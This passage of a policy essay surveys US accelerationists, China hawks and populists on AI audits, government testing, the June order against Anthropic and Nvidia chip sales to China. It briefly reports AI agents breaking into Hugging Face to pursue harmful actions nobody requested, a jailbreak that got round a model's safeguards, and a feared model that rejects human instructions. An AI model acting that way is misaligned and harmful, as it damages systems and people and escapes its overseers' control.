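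Marc Andreessen's objection is more basic, because he doubts the danger itself. In a 2023 essay, he called the fear that AI would kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is only mathematics, code and computers. Hausenloy (2025), who describes the essay, adds that accelerationists remember how environmental rules crippled nuclear power. If the danger is imaginary, an audit adds a burden and no benefit. That view was easier to hold before July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack shows that software can pursue harmful actions nobody requested, though not that AI could wipe out humanity.

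Andreessen founded the political fund Leading the Future with his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Texas Public Radio. The fund defends AI's growth as critical to countering China, which is a hawk's argument for an accelerationist policy. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the effort against Bores had failed.

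Brockman's own company, OpenAI, has taken a different position by endorsing a plan to require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The two positions may be less contradictory than they look, because a developer can want one federal rule and still oppose the politicians who write state rules.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes a slowdown and wants light regulation. Nvidia sells chips to most AI companies, so it would probably lose business if they trained fewer models. In September it launched tools for controlling AI agents from testing to deployment. More than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, joined, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Such tools may make agents safer without slowing anyone down, but each company decides whether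 to use them, and no one outside the company has to check.

### Private auditing as the alternative to a regulator

Other people who favour fast development accept auditors as long as the government doesn't do the auditing. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, gives the most developed version of this view in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote while a fellow at Fathom. He argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several private bodies should try different approaches.

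As in Fathom's plan, the government would license the private bodies, and developers that opted in would get some protection from tort claims (lawsuits over harm). Each body would publish its own standards and audit its developers every year. A developer would lose the protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly or deceitfully, according to Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*.

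Ball's two accounts offer developers different rewards. The paper limits protection to cases where customers misuse a developer's model, while the Hyperdimensional version covers all tort liability in the state. The broader protection would attract more developers, but it would leave more injured people unable to sue.

The plan suits an accelerationist because developers don't need permission to release a model, and any developer that dislikes the private bodies can stay under ordinary law. It also covers companies rather than individual models, which Ball prefers because developers update their models almost weekly. He also sees a benefit in having a private body pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

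Ball and Sacks both oppose a central regulator, but Sacks wants the threat of lawsuits to keep developers careful, while Ball offers relief from lawsuits as the reward for an audit. In his September post, quoted by Townhall, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Sacks could make much the same complaint about Ball's plan, even though a voluntary certificate is not an approval process.

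Many investors prefer something even looser. At a San Francisco technology conference in October, venture capitalists and AI founders were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. They may be willing to accept an outside auditor, since Trump's voluntary accord includes one, but their enthusiasm for self-policing is weak evidence that they want one.

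### Accelerationists and the June order

The June order against Anthropic tested how firmly accelerationists opposed government power over models. The government issued it after Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, alerted officials to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Masnick (2026), who writes the blog Techdirt, observes that venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models now cheered Trump for doing it. Sacks defended the order the next day, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics.

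Supporters of the order could reply that, unlike a permanent department, a single emergency measure doesn't keep other developers waiting and ends when the problem does. But anyone who fears that a regulator would penalize a model for its politics also has reason to worry about an order without published criteria.

Ball reached the opposite conclusion to the investors. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day delay uses about a quarter of it. Ball compared AI to the cryptocurrency industry, where even most committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules after the Biden administration used its powers unpredictably. He supports regulation partly for the sake of speed, because developers can plan for a known test but not for a surprise order.

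Ted Cruz, who led the 2025 effort against state AI laws, may have moved further. Before the midterms, he and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites Reuters. Cruz's two positions are compatible if he always objected to 50 sets of state rules, but a power to block releases is far stronger than an audit.

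### Why hawks disagree about testing

Hausenloy divides the hawks into two groups. "Accelerate America" hawks think any interference that slows American laboratories helps China. The other group would rather obstruct China, and they want rigorous security tests and closer control of the technology because they also worry about what an American model might do. Hausenloy was predicting how officials would behave, and he wrote in April 2025, before most of the events that now divide them. But his distinction helps explain how two people can agree about China and still disagree about testing.

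A review before release is worth the delay if:

(chance that it prevents a disaster) × (harm from the disaster) > (weeks of delay) × (harm from each week)

Suppose two hawks both think a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a week's delay. A 30-day review takes about 4.3 weeks, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.43% chance of preventing the disaster, and a 60-day review is worthwhile above about 0.86%. A hawk who puts the chance at 0.1% would reject both reviews, while one who puts it at 2% would accept both. These numbers are invented. A review that ran alongside other development would cause less delay.

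Hawks who want models checked worry that they could be stolen or misused. If China stole a model, it would get the results of American research without paying for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework would have to cover the security of its models' parameters, so an auditor could check whether the company was protecting them as promised. Someone might also use a model to design a weapon or attack American networks, and the NSA would look for these risks in Gottheimer's reviews.

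Besides those reviews, Gottheimer wants the federal cybersecurity agency to have enough staff and money to help protect hospitals, water systems and electric grids, according to MeriTalk. Another of his bills would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. He is therefore worried about American systems using Chinese models, as well as about China getting American ones.

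He argues against relying on private testers because they lack capacity and security clearances. But the government could clear selected auditors, as it clears defence contractors, so their lack of clearances is a better reason to vet them than to exclude them.

Lack of capacity is a harder problem, and government agencies have it too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. But in June, Ball knew nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. The NSA has far more people than METR, but it would have to hire the right ones from the same small field.

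In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes Ball's market-driven approach but sees limits to it once governments treat AI as a security matter. That seems right, because a state that regards a model as a potential weapon is unlikely to leave the whole judgement to a certifier the developer picked.

The best-known hawks on chips, Brian Mast and the Republican senators Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts, have made their positions on exports clear, but the reports on their bills don't include their positions on AI auditors. There is no evidence that they agree or disagree with one another about auditors.

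### Attacks on the evaluators' politics

Two days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the Pentagon began attacking effective altruism, the movement that critics associate with such evaluators. It posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

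Michael had also dismissed the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. He confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from the company, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Yet Michael does not oppose government power over AI companies, as his warning about further export controls, reported by the Cato Institute, shows. His statements suggest that he wants officials to decide which models are dangerous, but they don't show whether he would accept a private auditor with no ties to effective altruism.

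Sacks had made a similar attack in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wealthy effective altruists had supposedly built for $1 billion. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a few donors, according to Fortune (2025). Concentrated funding is a good reason to examine these groups' claims, but it can't explain all public distrust, since people who have never heard of effective altruism also worry about their jobs.

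The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) directs the charge at METR. It says METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague at OpenAI, and that METR's head, Beth Barnes, was close to the movement at university. It also counts staff who came from Oxford University as evidence of bias. METR should disclose Amodei's friendship with Christiano when it assesses Anthropic, but having studied or worked at Oxford is almost no guide to whether someone can read a log file correctly.

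Both camps attack evaluators over their links to effective altruism, with no visible split between them. Gottheimer's criticism of private testers is about their resources, not their ideology. If links to effective altruism disqualified an evaluator, the field would lose many of its few experienced people, and Congress would have more reason to give the work to a government agency, which accelerationists would dislike.

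### The quarrel over Nvidia's chips

The camps clash most openly over whether to sell chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require that Congress be told before advanced chips are sold and let it block the sales, much as it reviews major arms sales. In January Sacks endorsed a post that accused the bill of trying to limit Trump's authority. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell the chips but added, "I advise the opposite", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

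Both sides claimed to be tougher on China, and part of this quarrel was about whether Congress or the president should control sales. The activist Laura Loomer, who also opposed the bill, called it "pro-China sabotage," arguing that a Democratic Congress might use it to approve sales or delay Trump's restrictions.

Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents this as the best argument against the hawks. The argument depends on how Beijing would respond to the sales. If China supported Huawei just as strongly either way, selling it H200 chips would add to the country's computing power without doing much to hold Huawei back. There is little evidence so far, because none of the approved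 chips had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

The dispute grew much worse in November, when Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. American intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing rejects the claim, and Huang says he never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

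Trump's reason was largely economic. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang left, and Trump told reporters that "we are going to have to get back to making chips". Hawks in both parties saw a security failure. Banks, Ricketts and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called for Congress to put chip restrictions into the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked the administration in September to help remove such restrictions.

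At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks confronted Huang for calling the term "China hawk" a "badge of shame" and accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against one of his earlier bills. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, on the same day, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include three chip bills in the defence package. The bills were AI OVERWATCH; the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

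The administration was divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had wanted to limit China's access to chips. Officials told the newspaper that was Mint's source that Trump's policy changed suddenly after a call from Huang. By December the White House was signalling support for some of the restrictions.

Mast agrees with Huang that the United States needs a strong chip industry, but he wants to keep the industry's best products from China. The hawks are not trying to ruin Nvidia, and Mast said its destruction would be one of the best things that could happen for China.

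The chip dispute also bears on the argument about auditors. In its January rules, the administration made a third-party review a condition of selling H200 chips to China, even though it kept its testing of American models voluntary.

### The populist right

Steve Bannon wants a national regulator and a complete break with China in AI. He thinks the United States can slow down without losing. In September he asked a Washington conference why Americans were "letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us". The former Fox News host Tucker Carlson shares some of Bannon's worries, including lost jobs, children's safety and the technology industry's political power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Senator Josh Hawley has also warned about AI's risks to jobs and children.

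In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists were involved in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, so some Trump allies suspect that wealthy donors are using it as a front, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. But Bannon has his own reasons for wanting control over companies he distrusts, and those reasons would remain if the group closed.

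Like Amodei, Bannon would answer the China objection by restricting China's access to American technology, to make a slower pace at home less risky. But he would go much further and end ties with China in every part of the AI industry. Like chip controls, a complete break would take time to work, so slowing down before then would still reduce the American lead.

Bannon's alliance with Bernie Sanders has a similar problem. The two men can support the same regulator, but Sanders wants an immediate pause and a treaty with China, and that treaty would be difficult to negotiate during the kind of quarantine Bannon wants.

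### Where the main figures stand

The table shows how little the two labels settle. A blank means that none of the named sources gives a clear position.

| Person | Voluntary outside audits | Licensed, compulsory audits | Testing by a government agency | Power to stop a model | Chip controls on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Disputes METR's independence: Townhall | Against a FINRA-style body: Freedom Bunker | Against required tests before release: Freedom Bunker | Against an approval system, but defended the June order: Freedom Bunker | Endorsed criticism of AI OVERWATCH: Newsmax |
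| Marc Andreessen | | His fund opposes advocates of regulation: Texas Public Radio | | | |
| Jensen Huang | | Wants light regulation: Texas Public Radio | | | Against: The Business Times |
| Dean Ball | For, with legal protection: Ball | Prefers an opt-in system: Ball | Would encourage it for security risks: Ball | Objects to stops without clear standards: Hyperdimensional | |
| Ted Cruz | | | | Negotiating a power to block releases: Freedom Bunker | |
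| Josh Gottheimer | Useful to developers: MeriTalk | Not enough alone: Amuse on X | For, and compulsory: MeriTalk | Release would generally depend on following NSA advice: MeriTalk | |
| Emil Michael | | | | Would use export controls: Cato Institute | |
| Brian Mast | | | | | For: Newsmax |
| Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts | | | | | For: The Korea Times |
| Steve Bannon | | | For: Washington Examiner | Wants approval before release: Washington Examiner | For a complete break: Texas Public Radio |

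### What would change their minds

Sacks may be easier to persuade than his attacks on METR suggest. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he told Amodei and Altman, and he said he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models were frightening enough. An auditor could tell him whether they were. He would have to believe that the auditor was neutral, which might require including people as sceptical as he is on its team. He would also have to trust that its reports wouldn't lead to an approval system.

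Sacks himself fears that a developer will train a superintelligent model to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he calls "a recipe for Frankenstein". An auditor with access to training could check what the developer was rewarding, while a lawsuit could reveal this only after something had gone wrong.

Andreessen would have to accept that software can cause a catastrophe, and a much more damaging version of the Hugging Face attack might convince him. Even without changing his mind about the danger, he could support private audits if he came to think some rule was inevitable and Ball's was the least restrictive. Ball would have reason to support compulsory audits if the developers that most needed checking stayed out of a voluntary scheme.

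Hawks who fear delay mainly need to know whether a test could find a problem worse than losing a few weeks. They might accept audits that ran while training continued, even if they rejected a review that held up release. Gottheimer would have less reason to insist on the NSA if private auditors had clearances and enough staff, or if the agency regularly missed the deadlines in his bill.

To change their positions on chip sales, Huang would have to conclude that Huawei would advance just as quickly whether or not Nvidia could sell in China, and the hawks that their restrictions were helping Huawei more than they were slowing Chinese AI. Evidence about Huawei's production and China's total computing power could narrow that disagreement, but an audit of an American model would not.

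Bannon's position depends on China being unable to replace what it would lose in a break with the United States. If Chinese developers kept pace anyway, he would have to choose between slowing American AI and staying ahead. He might also turn against a national regulator if companies he distrusts or a president he opposed gained control of it.
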